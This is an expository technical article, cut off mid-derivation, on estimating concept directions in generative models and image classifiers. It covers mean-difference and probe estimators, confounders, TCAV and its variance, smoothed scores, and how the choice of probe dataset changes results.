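# Finding Directions for Human Concepts in Generative Models and Classifiers, and the Aligned Data This Requires

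## What a concept direction is and what ties it to a concept

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal space along which a property that a person can name, such as a smile or a striped texture, becomes stronger or weaker. Researchers use these vectors to edit what a network produces and to test what its output depends on. A network's internal state is only a long list of numbers, and nothing in the list marks a combination of them as "smile". Data has to link the numbers to the concept, and if that link is faulty, the direction can be wrong even when the mathematics is right.

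### The models and their spaces

A generator is a network that takes a list of numbers and returns an output such as a picture of a face. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) write it as a function $g$ that turns a code $z$ of random numbers into an image $g(z)$. The latent space is the space of all such codes. If a code has 512 numbers, every face the generator can make corresponds to a point in a 512-dimensional space, and moving gradually from one point to another changes the face gradually.

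A classifier goes the other way, from an image to a score for each of a set of labels, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". It computes these scores through a series of layers, and each unit in a layer has a value for every image. A layer's values for one image, written as a list, again make a point, and the space of these points is the layer's activation space. Photos of a zebra and a horse land at different points. Generators and language models have activation spaces too.

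A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, places images and text in one shared space, so a photo of a striped shirt should lie close to the words "a striped shirt".

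### When a concept has a direction

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, work with a strict definition. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one concept and in nothing else, and write $\phi(x)$ for the network's representation of $x$. The concept has a direction $v$ if, for every such pair,

$$\phi(x') - \phi(x) = \alpha v.$$

The size of the step, $\alpha$, may differ from pair to pair; $v$ may not.

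Real networks meet this only approximately, and often only for one kind of image. Sonthalia and colleagues examined 46 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector). For example, they tested the change from "two" to "three" in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, they found a consistent direction in every encoder. Across kinds, the direction from one carried over to another better than chance in only 47% of comparisons, and for "dry" to "wet" in only 18%. Some concepts do not lie on a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. "The direction for *striped*" is therefore shorthand for a direction in one layer of one model, estimated on one dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim is not well defined until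 someone specifies the layer, model and dataset.

### Two estimators

Suppose a researcher has a set $P$ of inputs with the concept and a set $N$ without it, and records the activation vector $a(x)$ of each input. The simpler estimator subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x).$$

The alternative is to train a small linear classifier, separate from the network under study, to tell the two sets apart. Training looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make $w \cdot a(x) + b$ positive on $P$ and negative on $N$. The equation $w \cdot a + b = 0$ then describes a flat boundary between the sets, and $w$ is its normal, the vector at right angles to it. One common way to fit it, ridge regression, sets a label $t_i$ to $+1$ or $-1$ for each input and minimises

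$$\sum_i \big(t_i - w \cdot a(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where the penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave the normal $w$ the name concept activation vector, or CAV; later authors use the name for the difference of means as well. With a generator, latent codes take the place of activations. Shen and colleagues scale the normal to length one, call it $n$, and edit a face by replacing $z$ with $z + \alpha n$: a positive $\alpha$ gives more of the concept, a negative one less.

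Both methods return a vector whatever the input, and Kim and colleagues point out that even a random set of images yields a CAV. Neither formula takes other concepts into account, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) observes, so nothing prevents the direction for "old" from being close to the direction for "wearing glasses".

The two estimators can also disagree on the same data. Suppose a concept adds $(1, 0)$ to a two-dimensional activation, and some unrelated variation pushes points back and forth along $(1, 1)$, equally in both sets. Averaging cancels the unrelated variation, so the mean difference is $(1, 0)$. The best classifier uses $w = (1, -1)$, which recovers the concept without error because it is perpendicular to the unrelated variation, but points 45 degrees away from what the concept adds. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*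 (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls the vector that the concept adds, here $(1, 0)$, the encoding direction, and the vector that recovers the concept, here $(1, -1)$, the decoding direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same problem with classifiers fitted to true and false statements in language models.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the mean difference with the linear classifier's normal in image classifiers. To get a true direction for reference, they altered individual images, for instance by printing a timestamp on a photo of a skin lesion, and recorded how the activations changed. On three datasets and in every convolutional layer they examined, the mean difference was closer to the true direction, while the normal separated the two sets better. How far the normal deviates from the true direction depends on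 the covariance of the activations, and therefore on the dataset.

Principal component analysis finds directions without labels. It first finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A person must still look at what changes along each direction and name it. Doumanoglou and colleagues add that the directions of real concepts need not be at right angles to each other, and that the method misses concepts that contribute little to the variance.

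Concept arithmetic is older than these image models. Lee and colleagues trace it to 2013, when researchers found that in a language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". The pattern did not always hold. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. By 2015 similar arithmetic worked on the codes of GANs. Around the same time, researchers began to train linear classifiers, which they called linear probes, on the layers of a network to see what information each layer held.

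### Reading, use and clean editing

The claim that a network "has a direction for smiling" can mean that the direction is readable, in use, or clean. A readable direction lets an observer tell from the activations whether the concept is present. A direction is in use if shifting the activations along it changes the output as a change in the concept would. A direction is clean if shifting along it changes that concept and leaves the others alone. Good labels and high probe accuracy show only that a direction is readable.

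*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) gives a very clear example of directions that can be read accurately but have almost no effect on a model's predictions. It studies a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that predicts sequences from a hidden process with three states. The ideal predictor has to track the probability of each state, and these probabilities can be computed exactly, so the correct response to any intervention is known. A plain least-squares probe recovered the probabilities almost perfectly, and its error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of a ridge probe's. But shifting the activations along the plain probe's directions left the predictions almost unchanged, whereas shifting them along the ridge probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as theory required. The network therefore used the information, but not along the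 directions that read it best, and the usual test on held-out data did not reveal this.

The same experiment gave a less stark result on Llama-2-7B, a language model. Emneby and colleagues probed for people's birth years, then swapped the component along the probe's direction between the model's representations of two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. Swapping along the plain probe's direction was no better than doing nothing, while swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved the error. This time, testing on fresh data did reveal the problem with the plain probe, whose error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

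The mismatch also occurs in reverse. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, the count could be decoded accurately from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them had a large effect, although a linear probe could barely decode the count. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and accuracy cannot show which direction the model uses, if any. Showing that requires an intervention or a close substitute, such as the directional derivative, which measures how fast an output score changes for a tiny step along the vector.

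A direction can pass that test and still change other attributes, a problem called entanglement. Shen and colleagues note that older people wear eyeglasses more often, and that an edit for one attribute can also change the other. Some of this entanglement may come from the generator, which learned from photographs in which age and glasses are correlated. Some can also come from the examples used to estimate the direction.

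### A confounder in two dimensions

Take an activation space with two dimensions. The concept, "smiling", adds $(1, 0)$ to a face's activations. A second property, "mouth open", adds $(0, 1)$, and it is present in 80% of the smiling faces and 20% of the others. Such a property is a confounder: it tends to occur together with the concept and leaks into the direction. The average smiling face sits at $(1, 0.8)$ and the average unsmiling face at $(0, 0.2)$, so

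$$v_{\text{mean}} = (1, 0.8) - (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.6).$$

The estimated direction, $(1, 0.6)$, is $\arctan 0.6$, or about 31 degrees, away from the true direction. Moving along it by one full step towards a smile also opens the mouth by 0.6 of a step. More photographs of the same sort will not help, because the estimate converges to $(1, 0.6)$ as the sample grows.

Now suppose the data consists of pairs showing the same face smiling and not smiling, with the mouth either open both times or shut both times. If the mouth is open, the difference is $(1, 1) - (0, 1) = (1, 0)$. If it is shut, the difference is $(1, 0) - (0, 0) = (1, 0)$. The average over any mixture of such pairs is therefore exactly $(1, 0)$.

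A linear classifier would also find $(1, 0)$ from the unpaired faces, because in this example the first coordinate alone separates them. With some noise in that coordinate, an open mouth would improve the prediction, so the classifier would give it weight.

These numbers are close to real ones. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed mean-difference vectors from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. White counted open mouths in 75% of the smiling faces and 23% of the unsmiling ones. The correlation between smiling and sex was weaker, with men making up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. Even so, in an online service White had set up to add and remove smiles, removing a smile also made the face look more male. White fixed this by duplicating images until both attributes were balanced. In the example above, balancing would put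 open mouths in half of each group and give a mean difference of $(1, 0.5) - (0, 0.5) = (1, 0)$.

Balancing needs a label for the confounder, and White soon had a confounder without one, because CelebA does not label brightness. Moving against a vector for "blurry" was meant to sharpen images, but it also brightened them, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA had marked dark photographs as blurry more often. White instead ran a blur filter over a large set of images and subtracted the mean code of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Moving against the resulting vector sharpened images without brightening them.

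### Three kinds of aligned data and their cost

Aligned data ties points in a model's space to concepts, or to points in another model's space. The least demanding form is a set of **labelled examples**, inputs marked as having or lacking the concept. These can be very easy to collect. Kim and colleagues ran some of their tests with 30 images per concept from a search engine. Labelling takes more work as the number of confounders grows, because each one that a researcher wants to balance needs its own label, and somebody must have thought of it beforehand. A partial remedy is to draw positives and negatives from the same class, which keeps properties typical of the class out of the direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this as usually necessary for isolating an artefact such as a mark on a photograph. An attribute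 classifier, a separate model that scores images for a known property, can supply thousands of labels, but they will include its mistakes.

**Matched pairs** are two inputs that differ in one concept and are otherwise as alike as possible. The estimator is the average difference within pairs, which is algebraically the same as the difference of means over the two halves of the data, so any advantage of using pairs comes from the data rather than the formula. Text pairs take little effort to make. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) added 23 concepts, each with 50 curated pairs, to an existing collection. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, filled in templates to produce sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad".

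For images, which took more work, Zeng and colleagues generated a neutral picture and used an editing model to move it towards each pole while keeping the subject, pose and background unchanged. They did this 100 times per concept, then inspected every pair by hand and redid the failures, which were fewer than 5%. The inspection matters because if the editing model also lightened every face it made happy, the direction would again include brightness.

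Pairs of images that differ only in the concept hardly exist among ordinary photographs. Even two handwritten digits differ in slant and stroke width as well as in value. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore used approximate pairs, matching each "2" to a "3" so that the total distance between paired digits in the network's internal space was as small as possible. This works to the extent that distance in that space reflects similarity in everything except the concept, and they had to assume that it does.

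**Paired representations** are the codes that two different models give to the same input. A researcher can run unlabelled photographs through a classifier and through CLIP, then fit a map from one space to the other. This takes computing time and access to the insides of both models, but nobody has to label or edit the photographs. The pairing only matches points between the two spaces, so a concept gets a name only if one of the spaces already has names in it. CLIP's space does, because CLIP learned from captions, which are labels that other people wrote earlier. If those captions link smiling with women, the map can carry that link over too.

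## Testing a classifier with example images

Labelled examples are enough to test whether a trained classifier responds to a concept that was never one of its class labels. Kim and colleagues introduced the CAV for this purpose, in a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). For example, TCAV can measure how strongly a network's score for "zebra" depends on stripes, giving a number between 0 and 1 for zebra photographs as a class. The network doesn't need to be retrained or modified.

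The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, which shades each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score depends on it. A map may highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. Each map also covers only one picture, so people have to look through many maps to form an impression of how the classifier recognises zebras in general.

### From images to a score

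A TCAV test needs images that show the concept, random images that serve as a contrast, and images of the class under study. The concept images can come from anywhere. For "striped", they might be photographs of striped objects from a search engine or a labelled texture collection. (Some later methods derive the vector from a written description instead.)

The researcher runs the concept images and the random images through the network and records the activations at one layer. In a convolutional network, each image's activations form a grid of width by height by channels, which the researcher flattens into a vector. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. This gives the CAV, $v$, which is scaled to length one and points towards the activations of the concept images.

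Now the class images come in. Let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for a zebra photograph $x$, and let $h_k(a)$ be the score that the rest of the network computes for class $k$ from activations $a$. The sensitivity of that photograph's zebra score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v.$$

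The gradient $\nabla h_k(a(x))$ lists how fast the class score rises with each unit's activation. If $S_k(x)$ is positive, a tiny step towards "striped" raises the zebra score of this photograph. The TCAV score is the share of the class images $X_k$ for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the CAV is $(0.8, 0.6)$, and five zebra photographs have the gradients $(2, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The dot products of these gradients with the CAV are the sensitivities: 2.2, 1.8, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.8. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

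A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it raises it for almost none. A score near 0.5 means the step has no consistent effect. The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive, so the photograph with a sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as the one with 2.2, and the score in the example would still be 0.8 if every sensitivity were a hundred times smaller. The 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra score.

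### The significance test

Even random images yield a CAV, and therefore a score, so a score can be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues keep the concept images fixed and refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the resulting TCAV scores differs from 0.5, halving the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses. They report only the concepts that pass.

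The test caught errors. At one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

A result can pass the test even when the effect is small, though. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the t-statistic is about 4.5, which is highly significant even though the effect hardly matters.

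All 500 fits also share the same concept images, so any peculiarity of those images affects every CAV. For example, when the CAV is a difference of means, each fit subtracts a new random average from the same concept average. If thirty randomly chosen pictures replaced the concept images, their average would also differ slightly from the average of all pictures. The 500 scores would then centre on a value that depends on this chance difference and need not be 0.5. A better baseline is the scores obtained by using sets of random images in place of the concept images. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, compared concept scores with scores for random images in this way.

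### Relative CAVs

The contrast set can also consist of images of other concepts. To get a relative CAV for "striped", a researcher trains the linear classifier to distinguish striped images from a mixture of dotted and meshed ones. Kim and colleagues proposed this because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions, which makes their separate scores hard to tell apart.

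Relative CAVs also help with confounders. Pictures in a texture collection tend to be close-ups that fill the frame, while most random photographs are not. A CAV for "striped" trained against random photographs will therefore point partly towards "close-up of a surface". Using dotted and meshed close-ups as the contrast set largely removes this effect, because both sets are then close-ups. However, the result is only comparative. A high relative score means that the zebra score rises in the direction from dots and mesh to stripes, and a different set of alternatives could change the result.

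### Results on two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied the method, mostly with relative CAVs, to GoogLeNet and the later classifier Inception V3. The concepts were colours, textures, objects, genders and races, none of which were among the networks' class labels. Many results were unsurprising. For example, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

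Before TCAV, other researchers had noticed that when they generated a picture to activate a network's "dumbbell" class, an arm appeared holding the dumbbell. TCAV measured this association with only 30 pictures per concept, and found that the concept "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts tested.

The networks were also sensitive to gender and race. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which agreed with an earlier, qualitative finding. The race effect was stronger in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already had an influence in earlier ones. Similarly, the linear classifiers separated colours accurately at every layer, but became more accurate at separating objects and people in later layers.

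The photographs that defined "female" may also differ from the contrast photographs in clothing, hair and setting, and the CAV can pick up all of these. For example, Kim and colleagues learned a CAV for "CEO" from photographs and ranked pictures of stripes by how closely their activations lined up with it. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the photographs wore suits. Kim and colleagues took this as a sign that the CAV reflected its concept, and suggested using such rankings to reveal biases in the example images. The ranking also shows that a confounder, in this case clothing, can influence the direction. The apron result is therefore good evidence that the network depends on something associated with women, but identifying what that is would require a test with more closely matched photographs.

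### A check against captioned images

Results like these are hard to check because nobody knows how much a zebra classifier should depend on stripes. Kim and colleagues therefore built a dataset for which they could estimate the right answer. It had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each picture had a one-word caption at the bottom. With no noise, the caption always named the class. At a noise level of 30%, a random word replaced the correct one in 30% of the pictures. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level, and each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

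Each network was tested on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. A drop in accuracy meant that it had been relying on the caption. For the TCAV scores, the CAV for the picture was made from images of the class, and the CAV for the caption was made from images with every pixel outside the caption shuffled.

The TCAV scores matched the accuracies well. For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the picture had the higher TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's TCAV score both rose as the captions became less reliable. The test is small, and accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth. It is also an easy case for CAVs, because captions and pictures are very distinct concepts.

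Kim and colleagues then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and used two kinds of saliency map, made for the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person did six tasks, all about one network. In each task, they saw four images with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were.

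People correctly identified the more important concept from the saliency maps only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other kind did not. These results are strong evidence against using saliency maps to judge which concept is more important, but weaker evidence for TCAV, because participants rated only saliency maps and nobody measured how well people interpret TCAV scores.

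### A model that grades eye disease

The most practical experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The model graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms or the scars left by laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts. Labels for these concepts are harder to get than labels for dumbbells, because recognising a microaneurysm takes training.

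For grade 4, the relevant signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, the model departed from medical practice. Microaneurysms, which are typical of that grade, had a high score, but so did another kind of aneurysm that is more common at grade 2. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate, which is consistent with a failure to separate the two grades properly. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the grade 2 aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

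Nobody made that change, so the experiment does not establish that the sign caused the errors. It does show a good use for the method, since a specialist with no knowledge of neural networks could recognise a medically odd score and connect it to a known fault.

### How much the score varies

If another draw of random images gives the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, about 16 degrees from the old one, the sensitivities of the five zebra photographs become 2.0, 1.0, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The drop comes from one photograph, whose sensitivity went from slightly positive to slightly negative. The score counts only signs, so this change lowers it as much as a large reversal would.

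Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied this instability in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. They warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and draw opposite conclusions. Their analysis shows that, with the concept images fixed, the variance of the CAV and of each image's sensitivity falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. They confirmed this on images, tables, text and image-text models, with $N$ between 10 and 300 and 50 CAVs at each value.

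The variance of the TCAV score, by contrast, fell at first in many settings and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images, whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. Tiny errors still determine the sign for those images however precise the CAV becomes, and because all images share one CAV, their signs can flip together.

In the extreme case, the class score is a linear function of the layer's activations. The gradient is then the same for every image, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the concept's score can only be 0 or 1. If the concept makes no difference to the class, its score is 0 in some runs and 1 in others, with an average of 0.5.

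The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves to the variance, and the level at which it flattens out can be read as a standard deviation. This standard deviation is about 0.04 for texture concepts at one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and about 0.15 at one layer of a film review classifier. For the concept "male" in a small network that predicts income, with one way of fitting the CAV, it is about 0.3, which makes a single score nearly useless.

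For a CAV with a stable direction, which is useful for editing activations, they recommend using the difference of means and putting as many random images as possible into one fit. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random images among several fits and averaging the scores, since the variance of an average over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$. Kim and colleagues' software already averages over runs.

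### Replacing the count with a smooth score

Averaging treats the symptom, because the trouble comes from counting signs. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a smooth function:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \Phi\big(\alpha S_k(x)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An image with a sensitivity near zero now contributes about a half, and a small change in the CAV changes its contribution only a little. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the steepness. A very large $\alpha$ brings back the ordinary count, while an $\alpha$ near zero gives every concept a score of 0.5.

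The steepness $\alpha$ should depend on how uncertain each sensitivity is. Let $\tau(x)$ be the standard deviation of $S_k(x)$ over repeated draws of the images used to fit the CAV. With $\alpha = 1/\tau(x)$, each term is the probability that the image's sensitivity would be positive if the CAV were fitted to unlimited data, assuming normally distributed errors and a flat prior. With $\alpha = 1/(\tau(x)\sqrt{s-1})$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ separate batches. This second choice is less steep when $s > 2$.

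In the zebra example, with $\tau = 0.5$ for all five photographs and the steeper setting, the first CAV gives $\Phi(4.4)$, $\Phi(3.6)$, $\Phi(0.8)$, $\Phi(0.4)$ and $\Phi(-1.6)$, which average 0.70. The second CAV gives an average of 0.63. Switching CAVs lowers the smooth score by only 0.07, whereas it lowered the count from 0.8 to 0.6.

Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single CAV to all the images, the opposite of Wenkmann and Garreau's advice. Under their assumptions, the smooth score from that CAV equals the average score from batches, taken over all possible ways of dividing the images. Using one particular division adds randomness, so the smooth score's variance is never higher, and for a neutral concept it is about a third lower. The single CAV also needs only one fit instead of $s$.

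Which of the two recommendations is better depends on the score. If the score counts signs, more data in one fit cannot settle the signs of borderline images, so averaging over runs is worthwhile. With a smooth score, dividing the data among runs only makes each CAV noisier. The smooth score needs an estimate of $\tau$, and its guarantee holds exactly only if the errors are normal with known covariance.

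Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. They tested ten attributes and ten species, used 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The less steep smooth score had the lowest variance and the ordinary count the highest, but the ranking of concepts hardly changed. The ordinary count is enough to find which of several clearly different concepts matters most. The smooth score is more useful when a concept's influence is in doubt.

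The bird experiment also exposed an error that smoothing cannot fix. Some attributes are much more common in some species than in others, so a CAV fitted to all birds with an attribute against all those without it partly separates species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second reference direction by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. The two references often gave considerably different scores. Some of the smooth scores got slightly worse with more data when judged against the species-balanced reference, because the CAV was converging on the confounded direction.

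### The choice of contrast images

Similar trouble can come from the images without the concept, which get much less attention than the concept images. In an earlier paper, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derived what several kinds of CAV converge to. For the difference of means, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{mean}}] = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{contrast}},$$

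where each $\mu$ is the average activation over the population that the images come from. The researcher chooses the contrast population, often without much thought, and it has as much weight in the formula as the concept.

The TCAV score can depend heavily on the choice of contrast images. For example, let one coordinate stand for stripes and another for indoor scenes, and suppose the striped images average $(1, 0.5)$ because half of them were taken indoors. If the contrast images are also half indoors and average $(0, 0.5)$, the CAV is $(1, 0)$. If they are landscapes and average $(0, 0)$, the CAV is $(1, 0.5)$. Suppose also that every zebra photograph has the gradient $(1, -3)$, so stripes raise the zebra score and indoor scenes lower it sharply. The sensitivity is $1$ with the first CAV and $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ with the second. Switching to landscapes therefore lowers the TCAV score for stripes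 from 1 to 0, although the network and the striped images are the same.

Trying another formula for the CAV may not reveal the problem. FastCAV, a quick method, subtracts the average activation of all the images from that of the concept images. When the two sets are the same size, the result is exactly half the difference of means, so it has the same direction and gives the same TCAV score. Ridge regression with a large penalty also comes close, because its solution is nearly proportional to the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. For sets of equal size, that sum is proportional to the difference of means. The penalty must be smaller for ridge regression to diverge from the difference of means in the way that Pahde and colleagues observed. Agreement between these methods is therefore weak evidence that a CAV is right.

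Someone could also exploit this dependence deliberately. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrated this on a ResNet-18 classifier of small photographs. For three classes, they chose whether the sensitivities should be positive or negative, then searched for a manipulated CAV that pushed them in that direction, moving the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. They present this as a worst case. The attack worked on the network's internal activations, so it doesn't show how much someone could shift the scores by selecting ordinary photographs.

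The concept images are also vulnerable. Brown and Kvinge subtly changed pictures of stripes so that the network's internal response to them no longer resembled its usual response to stripes. They used a variant of the TCAV score that averages the sensitivities and so takes their magnitude into account. At four layers of an image classifier, the changes lowered the score of "striped" for zebras from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.17 and 0.44. They could also raise scores, making pictures of corgis appear important for recognising honeycomb. Changes made for one network mostly worked on networks with different architectures too.

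Refitting with new random images does not protect against altered concept images, because every fit still uses them. Brown and Kvinge computed each score with 70 different random sets, and the effect of the alteration persisted. People also tend to reuse collections of concept images, so one altered collection could distort many tests.

In the same experiments, adding plain random noise to the striped pictures lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62 at one layer but barely changed it at another, from 0.68 to 0.67. This result matters more for most users, because a concept collection with grainier or more compressed pictures could plausibly shift a score in the same way, even if every label is correct.

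## The same concept learned from two labelled datasets

Fitting a concept activation vector requires labelled images, and researchers usually use whichever labelled collection already exists. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this choice matters by comparing two probe datasets, the concept-labelled collections used to examine a trained model, while keeping the network and method fixed. The two datasets gave almost unrelated vectors for the same concepts.

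### One classifier, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". They used two other datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), which both have labels for objects and their parts. They split each of these two datasets into 60% for fitting, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

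For each of 32 reasonably common concepts, they fitted one linear classifier per dataset to the activations of the layer before the output. They evaluated each classifier's weight vector by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it (guessing gives 50%). They also computed the cosine similarity of each concept's two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

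| Concept | AUC on ADE20k (%) | AUC on Pascal (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
| person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| tree | 96.8 | 89.2 | 0.172 |
| chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |
| mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

The paper's main text gives the average cosine as 0.078, but that is the median of the 32 values. A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. The layer has 512 units, and two random vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. Since 29 of the 32 cosines are positive, the paired vectors have something in common, but very little for vectors that both detect sofas with an AUC above 90%.

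Two other methods also gave different explanations depending on the dataset. One predicts the network's output from a short list of the objects in each image. Its top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the Pascal list included dog.

The other method, Network Dissection, names each neuron after the concept whose labelled image regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is highly active. Of 123 neurons, 60 (69 in the paper's appendix) got very different names from the two datasets. For example, one was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

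A neuron could respond to both concepts, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked, only 7 of the 69 neurons overlapped enough with both to count as doing so. However, the check can find a second concept only if the other dataset contains it. Another neuron's overlap with pool tables was 0.193 on ADE20k but 0.006 on Pascal, which may just mean that Pascal has hardly any pool tables.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreements come from differences between the image collections. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Bedroom images in Pascal tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Differences in frequency can't fully explain the disagreements, because "chair" is about equally common in the two datasets (16.7% in ADE20k and 13.5% in Pascal), and its two vectors are still nearly at right angles.

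### Why a low cosine need not mean a different encoding

A linear classifier's weights depend on everything else that varies in the data, so the cosines don't show that the network represents sofas differently in ADE20k and Pascal images.

This problem was familiar in brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned against assuming that the sensors with the largest weights are the ones that pick up the signal. In their example, two experimental conditions differ only at the first of two sensors, yet the best classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The classifier uses the second sensor to cancel noise at the first, which it can do because the noise at the two sensors is correlated. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

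The mathematics is short. Suppose a concept adds a fixed vector $s$ to the activations, and everything else varies with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whether or not the concept is present. A classifier with weights $w$ gives each image the score $w \cdot a$. The average scores of the two groups differ by $w \cdot s$, and the variance of the scores within each group is $w^\top \Sigma w$. The best classifier makes the gap as large as possible relative to the spread, so it maximises

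$$\frac{(w \cdot s)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto s$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} s.$$

The difference of means is simply $s$, whatever $\Sigma$ is.

Now take a layer with two units and let "sofa" add $s = (1, 0)$. Suppose the first unit also responds to windows, and the second responds to lamps. In one dataset, windows and lamps usually appear together, which gives the two units a correlation of $+0.8$. In the other, they rarely appear together, and the correlation is $-0.8$. If each unit has a variance of 1, then

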